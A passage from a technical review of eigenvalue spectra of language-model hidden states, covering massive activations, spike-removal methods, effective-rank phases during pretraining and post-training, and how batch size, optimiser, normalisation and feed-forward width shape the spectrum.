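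A rogue dimension is a coordinate that is unusual across many tokens, whereas a massive activation occurs in a few tokens. The two overlap, since rogue dimensions often took distinctive values for the first token and for full stops. Centring removes a rogue dimension that is large but constant. It did not help in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also varied greatly.

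Timkey and van Schijndel then set individual coordinates to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominated similarity had very little influence on the predictions.

### Remedies and what they discard

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. It discards little, only one token per text, but it works only if the spikes are confined to that token. Delisle and Tan recomputed the share of $\lambda_1$ without it, using texts of up to 128 tokens:

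| Model | All tokens | Without the first token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with a start-of-text marker | 96.6% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without the marker | 98.2% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

The spike can occur on an unexpected token. In LLaMA2-70B, *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* found it on some number tokens, such as "0" and "2".

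A cut-off on the norm removes spikes wherever they occur. In Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan excluded tokens with more than five times the median norm, which removed 0.8% of the tokens and lowered the share of $\lambda_1$ at layer 7 from 99.7% to 2.9%. The cut-off has to suit the layer, though. At layer 30, a cut-off of twenty times the median removed no tokens.

A cut-off can also create a false sudden change during a training run. With a cut-off of ten in the 100-token example, the first token's share would climb to 50% and then disappear at the next checkpoint, when the token exceeded the cut-off. It's safer to choose the excluded tokens once, from the final checkpoint, and exclude those at every checkpoint.

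Clipping keeps every token but caps each activation at a maximum value before the covariance is computed. If a spike exceeds the cap, clipping discards its original size, and $\lambda_1$ then depends largely on the cap the researcher chose.

Standardising divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, and it was the most successful correction in Timkey and van Schijndel's comparison with human judgements of word similarity. For eigenvalues it has a serious drawback, because it discards all differences in variance between coordinates, including any that training produced. It also compresses the values of ordinary tokens in the spiking coordinates. If one token in 100 has a massive value there, it ends up at about 9.95 and the other 99 near −0.1. Standardising does limit the effect of the spike, since four coordinates that spike together in a layer of 768 produce an eigenvalue of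 about 4 out of a total of 768, or 0.5%.

Another option is to remove the leading direction, but this also discards any ordinary variation along it. The leading direction changes when the spike forms, so this method would remove different things at different checkpoints.

Reporting the spectrum both with and without the spiking tokens avoids discarding any data. This requires computing a second covariance matrix but no extra runs of the network, and the difference between the two curves shows how much of $\lambda_1$ comes from the spike.

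### Does the spike belong in the measurement?

Trained models depend on the spike, so one objection to all these corrections is that a spectrum without it describes a network that doesn't exist. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's coordinate along the leading direction with the overall average, the loss of Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 2.58 to 8.44 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61. Shi and colleagues masked coordinates of the first token's input to attention in Qwen3-4B. Masking a tenth of them raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4 to 64.9, but masking all of them lowered it to 37.9.

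But a network can depend on a constant that carries no information about the text. Delisle and Tan also replaced the coordinate with its average for the same position, so first tokens kept their spike but it no longer varied between texts. Llama-3.1-8B's loss didn't change, and GPT-2's rose by only 0.004. Qwen's still rose to 4.44, probably because its spikes also occur at positions that differ from text to text. In text-classification tests on eight models, removing the leading direction changed average accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

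A network does not need a spike to learn well. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error for which lower is better. Adding a normalisation at the end of each block cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520 and improved perplexity from 10.1 to 9.8. Replacing RMSNorm with a bounded function applied to each activation separately cut the largest activation to 153, with a perplexity of 10.0. But not every change to the architecture suppresses the spike. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes models with a separate, protected channel for their answer, and the spike formed again inside that channel.

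The size of the spike is also a poor guide to model quality. When Sun and colleagues trained a model with the loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, its largest activation was ten times the baseline's and would contribute about a hundred times as much to the variance. Both models had a perplexity of 10.1. The spiking tokens' norms are therefore worth recording as a separate curve, next to a $\lambda_1$ computed from the remaining tokens.

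## How the spectrum changes while a language model is trained

As a language model trains, the effective rank of its hidden states usually falls, then rises two- to threefold, then falls again. Li and colleagues found this pattern in two families of open models. It is less clear how the three phases relate to a model's abilities. Later studies have reproduced the early fall more clearly than the late one.

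### Three phases of pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Li and colleagues measured the effective rank and spectral exponent of hidden states at checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, and of Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion. They used the final layer's hidden states at the last token of sequences from FineWeb, a collection of English web text.

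In the first phase, called "warmup", the learning rate is still increasing, and effective rank drops quickly as the hidden states collapse onto a few directions. Models write badly at this point. Given an opening sentence, OLMo-2 7B repeated one word or phrase over and over at step 1,000, but wrote coherent sentences at step 920,000.

In the next phase, called "entropy-seeking", variance spreads into more directions, so effective rank rises and the spectral exponent falls. In the final, "compression-seeking" phase, variance concentrates along the leading directions again, which lowers effective rank and raises the exponent.

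The phases also appeared in the same order in intermediate layers, in Pythia models with fewer than a billion weights, and on other datasets. In OLMo-2 1B, changing the number or length of the input sequences made no difference. But training doesn't always end with the third phase. OLMo-2 7B seems to have gone through another expansion and concentration late in its run of about 4 trillion tokens.

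Agreement among the Pythia models is weaker evidence than agreement among independently trained models would be, because they all trained on the same data in the same order with the same settings. A quirk of the data or the schedule could show up in every one of them. OLMo-2 is a more independent check. In both families, the learning rate declines for most of training, so the published checkpoints can't show whether the late concentration would happen without that decline.

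### What the models learned in each phase

To measure memorisation, Li and colleagues compared Pythia's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which predicts the next token by finding the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the training text and counting which tokens followed it there. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the probabilities that the two models give to answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. In 89% of cases the matching run had five tokens or fewer, so the score mostly reflects how well a model has learned common short phrases.

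In five Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, this score rose during the expansion, peaked late in it, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both the expansion and the concentration. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose steeply at about the time memorisation levelled off, so most of the gain came during the concentration.

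Li and colleagues conclude that models learn short phrases during the expansion and learn to use longer contexts during the concentration. The timing fits this conclusion, but the two tests differ in more than context length. SciQ offers four answers to choose from, while TriviaQA requires the model to produce the answer. Accuracy on a test like TriviaQA can jump even if the probability of the right answer has been rising gradually. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, saw this in small transformers learning tasks such as addition. The log-probability of the right answer got halfway to its final value 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy reached 50%. Plotting the probability of the correct TriviaQA answers would show whether Pythia's improvement was really sudden.

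Across checkpoints of the Pythia models, SciQ accuracy tended to be higher when effective rank was lower, with correlations from −0.64 to −0.89. But accuracy also improved during the expansion, when effective rank was rising. The negative correlation must therefore come from the rest of training, and a different choice of checkpoints could change its sign.

The p-values are tiny, about 0.0000002 for Pythia 6.9B, but they mean little because successive checkpoints of one run aren't independent. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) treats each training run as a single observation for this reason. Almost anything that drifts in one direction during training will correlate with accuracy.

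Li and colleagues describe their findings as primarily correlational. They also deleted the leading directions from trained models, but this experiment doesn't test whether a phase change causes a new ability.

### A toy model of the three phases

To explain the phases, Li and colleagues analyse a linear model trained with cross-entropy. The rows of a matrix $F$ are the hidden states of the training examples. A matrix $W$ turns each hidden state into one score per token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. The loss for each example is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct token. The inputs are perpendicular to one another, so learning from one example doesn't directly change the hidden state of another.

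Let $E$ be the table of prediction errors. For each example, it contains one minus the predicted probability for the correct token, and minus the predicted probability for every other token. Gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{dF}{dt} = \eta\,EW^{\top}, \qquad \frac{dW}{dt} = \eta\,F^{\top}E.$$

Each matrix's growth depends on the other matrix, as in the two-layer network with squared error. In that network a mode stops growing once it reaches its target, but with cross-entropy the hidden states can keep growing, because the predicted probability never quite reaches 1 and some error always remains.

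The model learns common tokens earlier than rare ones. Suppose there are four possible tokens and the model starts by giving each a probability of 1/4. Each example then pulls the weights of its correct token towards its hidden state with strength 3/4, and pushes the weights of the other three away with strength 1/4. A token that is correct for eight examples gets eight pulls per step, compared with one pull for a token that is correct for one example.

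**Growth in proportion to size.** The equations keep $F^{\top}F - WW^{\top}$ constant. If it starts at zero, $F$ and $W$ share the same singular values $\sigma_i$ along the same hidden directions, and

$$\frac{d\sigma_i}{dt} = \eta\,e_i\,\sigma_i, \qquad e_i = u_i^{\top}Ev_i.$$

Here $u_i$ is the pattern of direction $i$ across the examples and $v_i$ is its pattern across the tokens, so $e_i$ measures how much of the remaining error lies along that direction. The squared singular values are proportional to the eigenvalues of the uncentred covariance matrix, which gives

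$$\frac{d\lambda_i}{dt} = 2\eta\,e_i\,\lambda_i.$$

For $\lambda_1$ to gain share, more of the remaining error has to lie along the leading direction than along the others. If $e_i$ were the same for every direction, growth in proportion to size would multiply all the eigenvalues by the same factor and leave their shares unchanged.

Li and colleagues' simulation suggests how having too few dimensions can make $\lambda_1$ pull away from $\lambda_2$. The frequent tokens separate first, and the principal directions of the hidden states and the weights line up. Both matrices then expand, which makes the predictions for frequent tokens more confident and raises effective rank. By the time the rare tokens begin to separate, there are no spare directions, so the model has to separate them along directions it already uses, especially the leading one. After about 200 steps, $\sigma_1$ grows faster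 than $\sigma_2$, $\lambda_1$ pulls away from $\lambda_2$, and effective rank falls.

The late fall disappeared in each of the control simulations:

- With equally common tokens, effective rank kept rising after the initial phase.
- With four tokens and three dimensions, it also kept rising. Three dimensions are just enough to place four points at equal distances from one another.
- With squared error instead of cross-entropy, it rose quickly and levelled off. If some tokens were more common than others, the model learned only the most common ones.

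Real language models meet both conditions. Some tokens are far more common than others, and Pythia has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens but at most 5,120 activations per hidden state. However, the controls only show which conditions are necessary in this toy model. It has no attention, and its early phase does not come from a learning-rate warm-up. It also lacks the normalisation that limits how far a transformer's final hidden states can grow.

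Billa's small transformers provide a rough test of the toy model. Their vocabulary has 41 characters and their hidden states have at least 128 activations, so the toy model predicts no late concentration. Billa describes a collapse and a recovery in these networks, and reports a late decline only in Pythia. This agrees with the prediction, but Billa wasn't testing it. A proper test would train models that differ only in vocabulary size.

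Li and colleagues report effective rank and the spectral exponent for real language models, but not $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$. A fall in effective rank doesn't by itself show that $\lambda_1$ grew. The rise in the spectral exponent confirms that the spectrum became steeper overall, but it isn't specific to the first eigenvalue. The separation of $\lambda_1$ from $\lambda_2$ is therefore a result only for the toy model, and whether it occurs in Pythia and OLMo-2 remains a guess.

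### Later studies of pretraining

Billa repeated part of the analysis on Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 2.8 billion weights, using seven sets of prompts that ranged from grammar tests to general text. Effective rank fell by 50% to 90% within the first 32 to 256 steps in every model and on every prompt set, and then partly recovered. The late fall was much smaller. On general text in the 2.8-billion model, effective rank fell 7%, from 520 at step 100,000 to 484 at step 143,000.

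Billa's numbers aren't directly comparable with Li and colleagues', because the two papers use different formulas for RankMe. Billa computes the shares from singular values, as in the original definition, while Li and colleagues compute them from eigenvalues. For the eigenvalues 6, 3 and 1, the singular-value formula gives 2.82 and the eigenvalue formula gives 2.45. The gap can be much larger when there are massive activations. In a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B, Wang measured 1.06 with eigenvalues and 120 with singular values.

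In Billa's small transformers, the collapse was largest in the layers nearest the output for all 32 tested combinations of task and model size. So although Li and colleagues found the phases at every depth, the amount of change may differ between layers.

Billa also asked whether the spectrum changes before behaviour does. In the small transformers, effective rank always reached its minimum before the model reached 50% accuracy on hard tasks such as multiplication. Pythia 2.8B showed the same order on a logical deduction test. Effective rank on the test prompts reached its minimum at step 32, but accuracy was still zero at step 10,000 and reached 24% at step 50,000.

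This order is less informative than it seems, because effective rank reaches its minimum very early whatever the task, so any ability that takes thousands of steps to learn will appear afterwards. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the early value of effective rank didn't predict which one the model would learn first. In Pythia, the spectrum and the behaviour changed at the same time on the seven easier sets of prompts.

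Liu and colleagues found that the phases are not universal. They plotted effective rank against the fraction of training completed for three architectures at several batch sizes. Effective rank fell, rose and fell again most clearly at intermediate batch sizes. With very small or very large batches, it often moved in only one direction or changed little. The phases were also easier or harder to see depending on how the runs were aligned, since two runs may peak at the same loss but after very different numbers of tokens. Liu and colleagues therefore treat the phases as secondary evidence rather than a general law of training. Their runs drew on datasets of 10 or 100 billion tokens, a small fraction of OLMo-2's 4 trillion, so some may have ended before a late concentration could begin.

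*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of Pythia 1.4B as a phase transition. The study uses different measurements, tracking how distinguishable documents are from one another and how many dimensions each document occupies. It supports the broader idea that training reorganises the hidden states, but it isn't a replication of the three spectral phases.

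### Post-training

After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Li and colleagues followed Tülu 3.1, which is based on Llama-3.1-8B, through three such stages:

| Stage | What the model learns from | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Instructions paired with good responses | Rose steadily |
| Direct preference optimisation (DPO) | Pairs of responses, one preferred to the other | Rose steadily |
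| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | Its own answers, with a reward for each one that passes an automatic check | Fell steadily |

For DPO, they suggest that the rise comes from the form of the loss. Let $r_w$ and $r_l$ measure how much the model has raised the log-probability of the preferred and the rejected response, multiplied by a constant. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}.$$

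This has the same form as a contrastive loss, which trains a network to tell a matching example from a non-matching one. Contrastive training raises effective rank in image networks, so a similar effect in language models is plausible, but Li and colleagues offer only this analogy as support.

Li and colleagues tested a model on AMC-23, a set of competition mathematics problems, and counted a problem as solved if at least one attempt was correct. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more problems than it had before when given 16 attempts at each, but fewer when given 256.

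For example, suppose a model originally solves problem A on 10% of attempts and problem B on 1%, and reinforcement learning raises its success rate on A to 50% but lowers its rate on B to zero.

| | Original model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of solving a problem in 16 attempts | 48% | 50% |
| Average chance of solving a problem in 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Li and colleagues suggest that a higher effective rank helps a model search among different solutions, but their evidence comes from one model and one set of problems. Reinforcement learning also trains a model to repeat whatever earned a reward, which could by itself reduce the variety of its answers and perhaps lower effective rank too. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to change effective rank without changing the rewards.

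Li and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo-2 1B from different pretraining checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. Starting from later checkpoints lowered the loss on held-out conversations from the same set, but the loss on a different set, AlpacaFarm, levelled off or rose slightly. They then compared models fine-tuned on Anthropic-HH with models fine-tuned on AlpacaFarm, using another language model as the judge. The Anthropic-HH versions won 14% of comparisons when fine-tuning started from an early checkpoint and 9% when it started from a late one.

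Li and colleagues associate a high effective rank with greater sensitivity to the choice of fine-tuning data, because later checkpoints had a higher effective rank. Those checkpoints had also trained for longer, and the experiment can't separate effective rank from training time. In the same model, SciQ accuracy was higher when effective rank was lower, so it is hard to judge a single value as good or bad.

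Other models don't always follow the pattern for supervised fine-tuning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* that effective rank fell from 74% to 58% of its maximum over four successive rounds of supervised fine-tuning. Most of their experiments used LoRA, a method that restricts each weight update to a few directions, which may explain part of the difference. The evidence is thin because the figures come from a single sequence of stages in one unnamed model family and have no error bars.

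Wang's experiments are better controlled. Wang fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-0.6B for 1,000 steps under several conditions, with three random seeds each, and measured the final layer on the same held-out text throughout. The effective ranks in this table use eigenvalues:

| Fine-tuning of Qwen3-0.6B | Loss on held-out text | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not reported | 192 |
| Ordinary | 2.53 | 175 |
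| Learning rate 15 times higher | 3.15 | 183 |
| The same eight examples repeated | 4.43 | 329 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered effective rank slightly, but effective rank rose in Tülu. The largest rise came from repeating eight examples, which left held-out loss 75% higher than ordinary fine-tuning did. Wang reports that in this condition $\lambda_1$ fell from 84.8 to 74.5 while total variance rose from 650 to 820, so $\lambda_1$'s share dropped from 13% to 9%. Variance moved from the leading direction into the tail as the model overfitted.

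With the high learning rate, the loss was clearly worse, but the small difference in effective rank was within the variation between seeds. Damage can therefore raise effective rank or leave it almost unchanged. Wang built a monitor that tracks several spectral statistics for movement in either direction, and tested it on three kinds of harmful fine-tuning. It detected the damage in all nine runs, but in eight of them the damage was already visible in the held-out loss.

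## What spectra reveal about batch size, optimiser and architecture

Two training runs can reach the same loss with clearly different hidden-state spectra, so researchers have tried using spectra to choose batch sizes, optimisers and network designs. In the most promising result so far, the tail of the spectrum early in training ranked batch sizes by how much text each would need. But most comparisons use only a few runs, and neither a steeper nor a flatter spectrum consistently indicates a better model.

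### Equal loss, different spectra

The batch size is the number of sequences a model processes between weight updates. Liu and colleagues trained 12-layer language models with six batch sizes, from 1 to 32, and 36- and 48-layer models with four batch sizes each. The largest model had 3.57 billion weights. All the models came from modded-NanoGPT, an open project for training small language models as fast as possible. Sixteen variants of the 12-layer model form a series, each adding one change to the previous one.

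Comparing batch sizes is fair only if each has a suitable learning rate, so Liu and colleagues searched for one separately for each combination of variant and batch size. They tried several rates for 50 million tokens, kept the better half until 150 million, and kept the better half of those until 500 million. They then used the best rate for each combination to train the 12-layer models to a validation loss of 3.2.

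At equal loss, the spectra of the deepest layer still differed systematically between batch sizes. Most of these runs used Muon, an optimiser that takes the singular value decomposition of each weight matrix's gradient, $G = U\Sigma V^{\top}$, and updates the weights in proportion to $UV^{\top}$. A gradient direction with a singular value of 10 therefore gets the same size of update as one with a singular value of 0.1. When Liu and colleagues switched one variant to Adam, the spectra still depended on batch size, but less strongly. They suggest that small batches give noisy gradients and that Muon enlarges the weak, noisy directions along with the useful ones.

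### Ranking batch sizes early in training

Liu and colleagues then tested whether an early spectrum could predict how many tokens a run would need to reach its target loss. They fitted the spectral exponent over ranks 100 to 200 in 12-layer models, 200 to 400 in 36-layer models and 400 to 800 in 48-layer models. Within each family (one variant trained at several batch sizes), runs with steeper tails needed more tokens. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the 12-layer families and 0.95 for the larger ones, where 1 means that the runs fall in the same order on both measures.

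Each of these correlations is based on very few points. Four batch sizes can be ordered in 24 ways, so a perfect ranking arises by chance one time in 24, or one time in 720 for six batch sizes. With four runs, swapping one neighbouring pair lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so three perfect rankings and one with such a swap would average 0.95.

Good rankings in several model families are unlikely to be luck. But the families are successive modifications of one model, trained on much the same text, so whatever makes a batch size inefficient in one family probably does so in the next. The rankings therefore provide far fewer independent tests than there are families.

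A simple rule based on batch size might also do fairly well without any measurement. Small batches tended to need more tokens, and a batch size of about 8 was the most efficient in most variants. The loss at the same early checkpoint is another obvious predictor, and it takes no extra work to record. Liu and colleagues don't report how either compares with the spectral exponent.

The method also requires choosing a layer and a fit window. Only the deepest layer gave a consistent signal in the 36-layer models, and the fit window moves outward as models get larger. Timing also matters, because in three of the 12-layer variants the correlation started strongly negative before turning positive. Someone who measured too early could have picked one of the least efficient batch sizes. In three other variants, the correlation peaked and then fell to about 0.5.

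The best time to measure was about 20% of the way through training in every variant. Finding that point requires knowing how long the run will last, which is what the method is supposed to predict. Measuring after a fixed number of tokens doesn't require knowing the run's length, but that number is a different fraction of each run.

### A task with known features

To explain why a flatter tail might mean faster learning, Liu and colleagues use a task whose features are known in advance. A sequence starts at position $a$ on a clock with $c$ positions and moves forward by the same number of positions each time. The model has to predict the next position. For example, on a clock with 12 positions, a sequence that starts at 3 and moves 5 positions at a time goes 3, 8, 1, 6, and the correct prediction is 11.

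The natural features are waves around the clock, known as Fourier modes:

$$\chi_r(a) = e^{2\pi i r a/c},$$

where $r$ is the number of cycles in one trip around. Moving forward a fixed number of positions only multiplies each wave by a constant, so a linear model with the same symmetry learns every mode independently. If the correct strength of mode $r$ is $\beta_r$ and the model starts from zero, its learned strength is

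$$a_r(t) = \beta_r\left(1-e^{-\kappa_r t}\right),$$

where $\kappa_r$ is the learning rate for that mode. The corresponding eigenvalue of the hidden states is $a_r^2$.

This model shows how runs with equal loss can have different spectra. Suppose there are two modes, each with a correct strength of 1:

| | Learned strengths | Sum of squared errors | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
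| Run B | 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.81 and 0.09 |

Liu and colleagues model the tail by assuming that $\beta_r^2$ falls as $r^{-p}$ and that the learning rate of each mode is $\kappa_r=\eta r^{-q}$. Modes that the network has finished learning form a head with exponent $p$. In the tail, where learning has barely begun, $a_r$ is approximately $\beta_r\kappa_r t$, so the exponent is $p+2q$. A larger $q$ makes the tail steeper because it slows the learning of high-rank modes relative to low-rank ones.

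Now compare runs that have made equal progress on some early mode $r_h$. The time needed to learn all modes up to rank $R$ is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{R}{r_h}\right)^q.$$

When $p=1$, $r_h=10$ and $R=1{,}000$, increasing $q$ from 0.5 to 1 raises the tail exponent from 2 to 3 and makes the run ten times as long.

The boundary between head and tail lies near rank $(\eta t)^{1/q}$ and moves to higher ranks during training. Once it reaches a fixed fit window, the exponent fitted there no longer describes the unlearned tail. This may be why the prediction becomes less accurate in some variants. It is also a reason to fit at higher ranks in larger models, if those models have learned more directions.

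However, the equations don't explain why batch size would change $q$. They allow each batch size its own $\eta$ and $q$, and they leave out gradient noise, the most obvious thing that batch size affects.

Liu and colleagues also trained a two-layer transformer on this kind of task with five batch sizes. When they used Muon, the exponent over ranks 10 to 40 ordered the batch sizes perfectly about 20% of the way through training, which has a 1 in 120 probability by chance. They then took the Fourier transform of the hidden states and found that the energy was spread over many modes at the start of training, but most of it was in a few by the end.

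Untying, which gives the model separate weights for reading and predicting tokens, contributed most to this concentration. It had about five times the effect of switching to Muon or of adding RoPE, a way of encoding the relative positions of tokens. Researchers can check whether the directions gaining variance are the ones this task requires, but they can't do the same for ordinary text because it has no list of correct features.

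### Better learning or faster execution

In the same study, Liu and colleagues compared each 12-layer variant with its predecessor by the number of tokens it needed to reach the target loss and the number it processed per second. Some changes that reduced the tokens needed, such as untying, also shifted the head of the final spectrum. Changes that mainly increased speed, such as calculating the output scores with 8-bit numbers, shifted it less.

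But some changes improved learning without moving the leading eigenvalues much. One restricted attention to a window of nearby tokens, and its effect showed up mainly in the spectrum of the gradients. So a change that barely moves the leading eigenvalues may still affect more than training speed.

The token counts show whether a change improved learning, so the spectrum can at most suggest how. Liu and colleagues sorted the existing changes after seeing their results, and only at a batch size of 8. They didn't test whether a new change could be classified from its spectrum alone. Because they pooled every token, massive activations may also explain part of the movement in the head of the spectrum.

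### Before and after the nonlinear function

Jha and Reagen trained a GPT-2 model with 125 million weights on Python code. The participation ratio in its feed-forward blocks was higher after the nonlinear function than before it throughout training. The leading eigenvalues also accounted for smaller shares of the variance after the function. Jha and Reagen describe this as "reinjecting" variance into directions that the model had been underusing.

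A two-activation example shows how this can happen. Suppose the activations are $z$ and $-z$, where $z$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution. All the points lie on one line, so the eigenvalues are 2 and 0 and the participation ratio is 1. After applying ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the points lie on two perpendicular half-lines, the eigenvalues are 0.50 and 0.18, and the participation ratio is 1.64. The extra dimension comes from bending the line, although $z$ is still the only quantity that varies.

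How much the activation function flattens the spectrum depends on its input. Jha and Reagen removed LayerNorm from GPT-2 and compared ReLU with GELU, a smoother alternative. In the first layers of the GELU model, almost all the variance stayed in a few directions even after the activation function. In the first two layers of the ReLU model, the activation function raised the participation ratio by a factor of roughly 20 to 300. Removing LayerNorm raised perplexity from 2.71 to 3.22 with GELU and from 2.77 to 2.99 with ReLU, so ReLU was better only without LayerNorm.

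### AdamW and Muon

Jha and Reagen also trained GPT-2 models on web text with AdamW, Muon and a related optimiser called Dion. Muon had the lowest perplexity each time:

| Model | AdamW | Dion | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million weights, 512-token texts | 33.2 | 27.7 | 25.7 |
| 160 million weights, 512-token texts | 39.3 | 33.6 | 31.0 |
| 160 million weights, 1,024-token texts | 34.3 | 29.3 | 27.1 |

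With AdamW, the spectrum of the inputs to the nonlinear function collapsed onto a few directions in early layers. The function then greatly raised the participation ratio, but in the early and middle layers the ratio was still lower than with Muon or Dion. With Muon, the spectrum was already fairly flat before the function, and the function changed it much less. Jha and Reagen call the AdamW pattern "repair" and the Muon pattern "refinement".

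Muon's flatter spectra make sense, since Muon gives every direction of the gradient equal weight. The flatter spectra don't necessarily cause its lower perplexity, because changing the optimiser changes many other things too. Three optimisers would also fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six, and the match depends on the choice of layer. After the activation function, Muon had the highest participation ratios in the middle layers, while Dion's were high mainly in the early ones.

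A spectrum might also help set an optimiser's parameters. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) starts from a theory in which the best value of $\kappa$, an exponent in the momentum schedule, is one divided by the spectral exponent of the data. Activation covariances in its transformers had exponents of about 1.2 to 1.3, which predict a $\kappa$ between 0.77 and 0.83. The best values in training were close to this, between 0.75 and 0.85. However, the exponents differ between layers and change during training, so the match depends partly on which ones are used.

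### Where to put normalisation

A transformer can normalise the input to each part of a block (PreLN) or normalise the residual stream after adding that part's output (PostLN). MixLN uses PostLN in some layers and PreLN in others. In GPT-2 with its standard feed-forward width of 3,072, the median participation ratio after the nonlinear function was 1,002 with PreLN, 274 with MixLN and 240 with PostLN. This fourfold gap went with a difference of only about 4% in perplexity. The best placement also varied between models:

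| Model | PreLN | MixLN | PostLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | 2.71 | 2.81 | 2.83 |
| LLaMA, 70 million | 34.2 | 33.9 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA, 130 million | 26.4 | 26.8 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA, 250 million | 24.5 | 24.2 | Unstable |
| LLaMA, 1.3 billion | 21.2 | 1,457 | Unstable |

The perplexities are comparable only within the GPT-2 row or among the LLaMA rows, because the two families were trained on different data. Jha and Reagen argue that the spectra match the ranking in each row, but their argument for the 130-million-parameter model could also fit a different ranking. PostLN had higher participation ratios in layers 6 to 9, while PreLN had higher ones elsewhere, especially in layer 10. If PostLN had achieved the best perplexity, the same argument could have cited layers 6 to 9 as the explanation.

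A high participation ratio can also accompany worse predictions. Jha and Reagen tried several ways of constraining the feed-forward weights in GPT-2 without LayerNorm. Placing the weight vectors on a sphere gave a participation ratio above 600 and a perplexity of 3.12. Limiting each matrix's largest singular value gave a ratio of about 200 and a better perplexity of 3.00. They attribute the first model's worse perplexity to its leading eigenvalues, which still dominated the spectrum despite the higher ratio.

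For MLP-Mixer, the image network, they write that the version with the flattest spectrum was the most accurate, but their accuracy table gives that version 67.0% and another version 67.9%.

Jha and Reagen also propose monitoring training with these statistics. Before the nonlinear function, the correlation between participation ratio and validation loss across a run's checkpoints was −0.97 or stronger. This is weak evidence for the proposal, since each quantity drifts in one direction during training. After the function, the correlation in standard GPT-2 was −0.94 when they used every token in the batch but only −0.14 with a tenth of the tokens. A monitor based on that spectrum would need far more data than one that records the loss.

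### How models use a wider feed-forward block

A wider feed-forward block has more directions available, but a model might not spread its variance over them. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen trained LLaMA-style models with blocks from one to eight times as wide as the residual stream. They then fitted power laws of the form

$$\text{rank} \propto D^{\beta},$$

where $D$ is the width of the block. If $\beta=1$, doubling the width doubles the rank.

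| LLaMA model with PreLN | $\beta$ for effective rank | $\beta$ for participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million weights | 0.88 ± 0.49 | 0.45 ± 0.78 |
| 130 million | 1.07 ± 0.29 | 0.60 ± 0.41 |
| 250 million | 0.87 ± 0.35 | 0.41 ± 0.67 |

In the 130-million-parameter model, the effective rank rose from 135 in the narrowest block to 1,257 in the widest, while the participation ratio rose only from 14 to 53. Jha and Reagen conclude that extra width mostly adds low-variance directions and that the number of dominant directions soon levels off.

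The two exponents differ in the same direction in all three models, so the gap may well be real. But every interval for the participation ratio includes 1, which would mean growth in proportion to width, and two also include 0, which would mean no growth.

NerVE's GPT-2 results also weaken the case for an early plateau. As the width increased eightfold, the participation ratio rose from 292 to 1,822 with PreLN, equivalent to a $\beta$ of about 0.88, but fell from 95 to 71 with PostLN. The GPT-2 and LLaMA models used different training data and nonlinear functions, so it's unclear which difference matters.

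Jha and Reagen suggest that widening a block beyond about 2.67 to 4 times the width of the residual stream brings diminishing returns. To show this, they would need to compare the perplexities of wide and narrow models with the same total number of weights, because their wider models are also larger. Low-variance directions can still improve predictions, so a plateau in the participation ratio doesn't mean the extra width is wasted.

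An extreme collapse is easier to interpret. With PostLN, the 250-million-parameter LLaMA model trained normally at the narrowest width but failed at 2.67 and 4 times that width. In the failed runs, nearly all the variance moved into one or two directions within a few thousand steps, and perplexity ended above 1,400. Weight normalisation, which controls the length of each weight vector separately from its direction, prevented the collapse and lowered perplexity to 25.1 and 24.3 respectively. The failed runs were easy to identify from the spectrum, but also from perplexity alone.

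### Is a steeper or a flatter spectrum better?

The published results point both ways, but they concern different measurements:

| Study | Where it measured | Part of the spectrum | Outcome | Better runs or checkpoints had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, 2025 | Hidden activations | Power-law exponent | Generalisation | A steeper spectrum |
| Li and colleagues | Final layer, last token | Whole spectrum | Accuracy on science questions | A steeper spectrum |
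| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Deepest layer, all tokens, early in training | Ranks 100 to 800, depending on model size | Tokens needed to reach a given loss | A flatter tail |
| Jha and Reagen, 2026 | Inside feed-forward blocks | Whole spectrum, especially the head | Perplexity | Usually a flatter spectrum |

Some of these results are compatible. A spectrum can have a dominant head, which lowers its effective rank, and also a flat tail at ranks 100 to 200. The spectrum inside a feed-forward block can also flatten while the residual stream's spectrum gets steeper.

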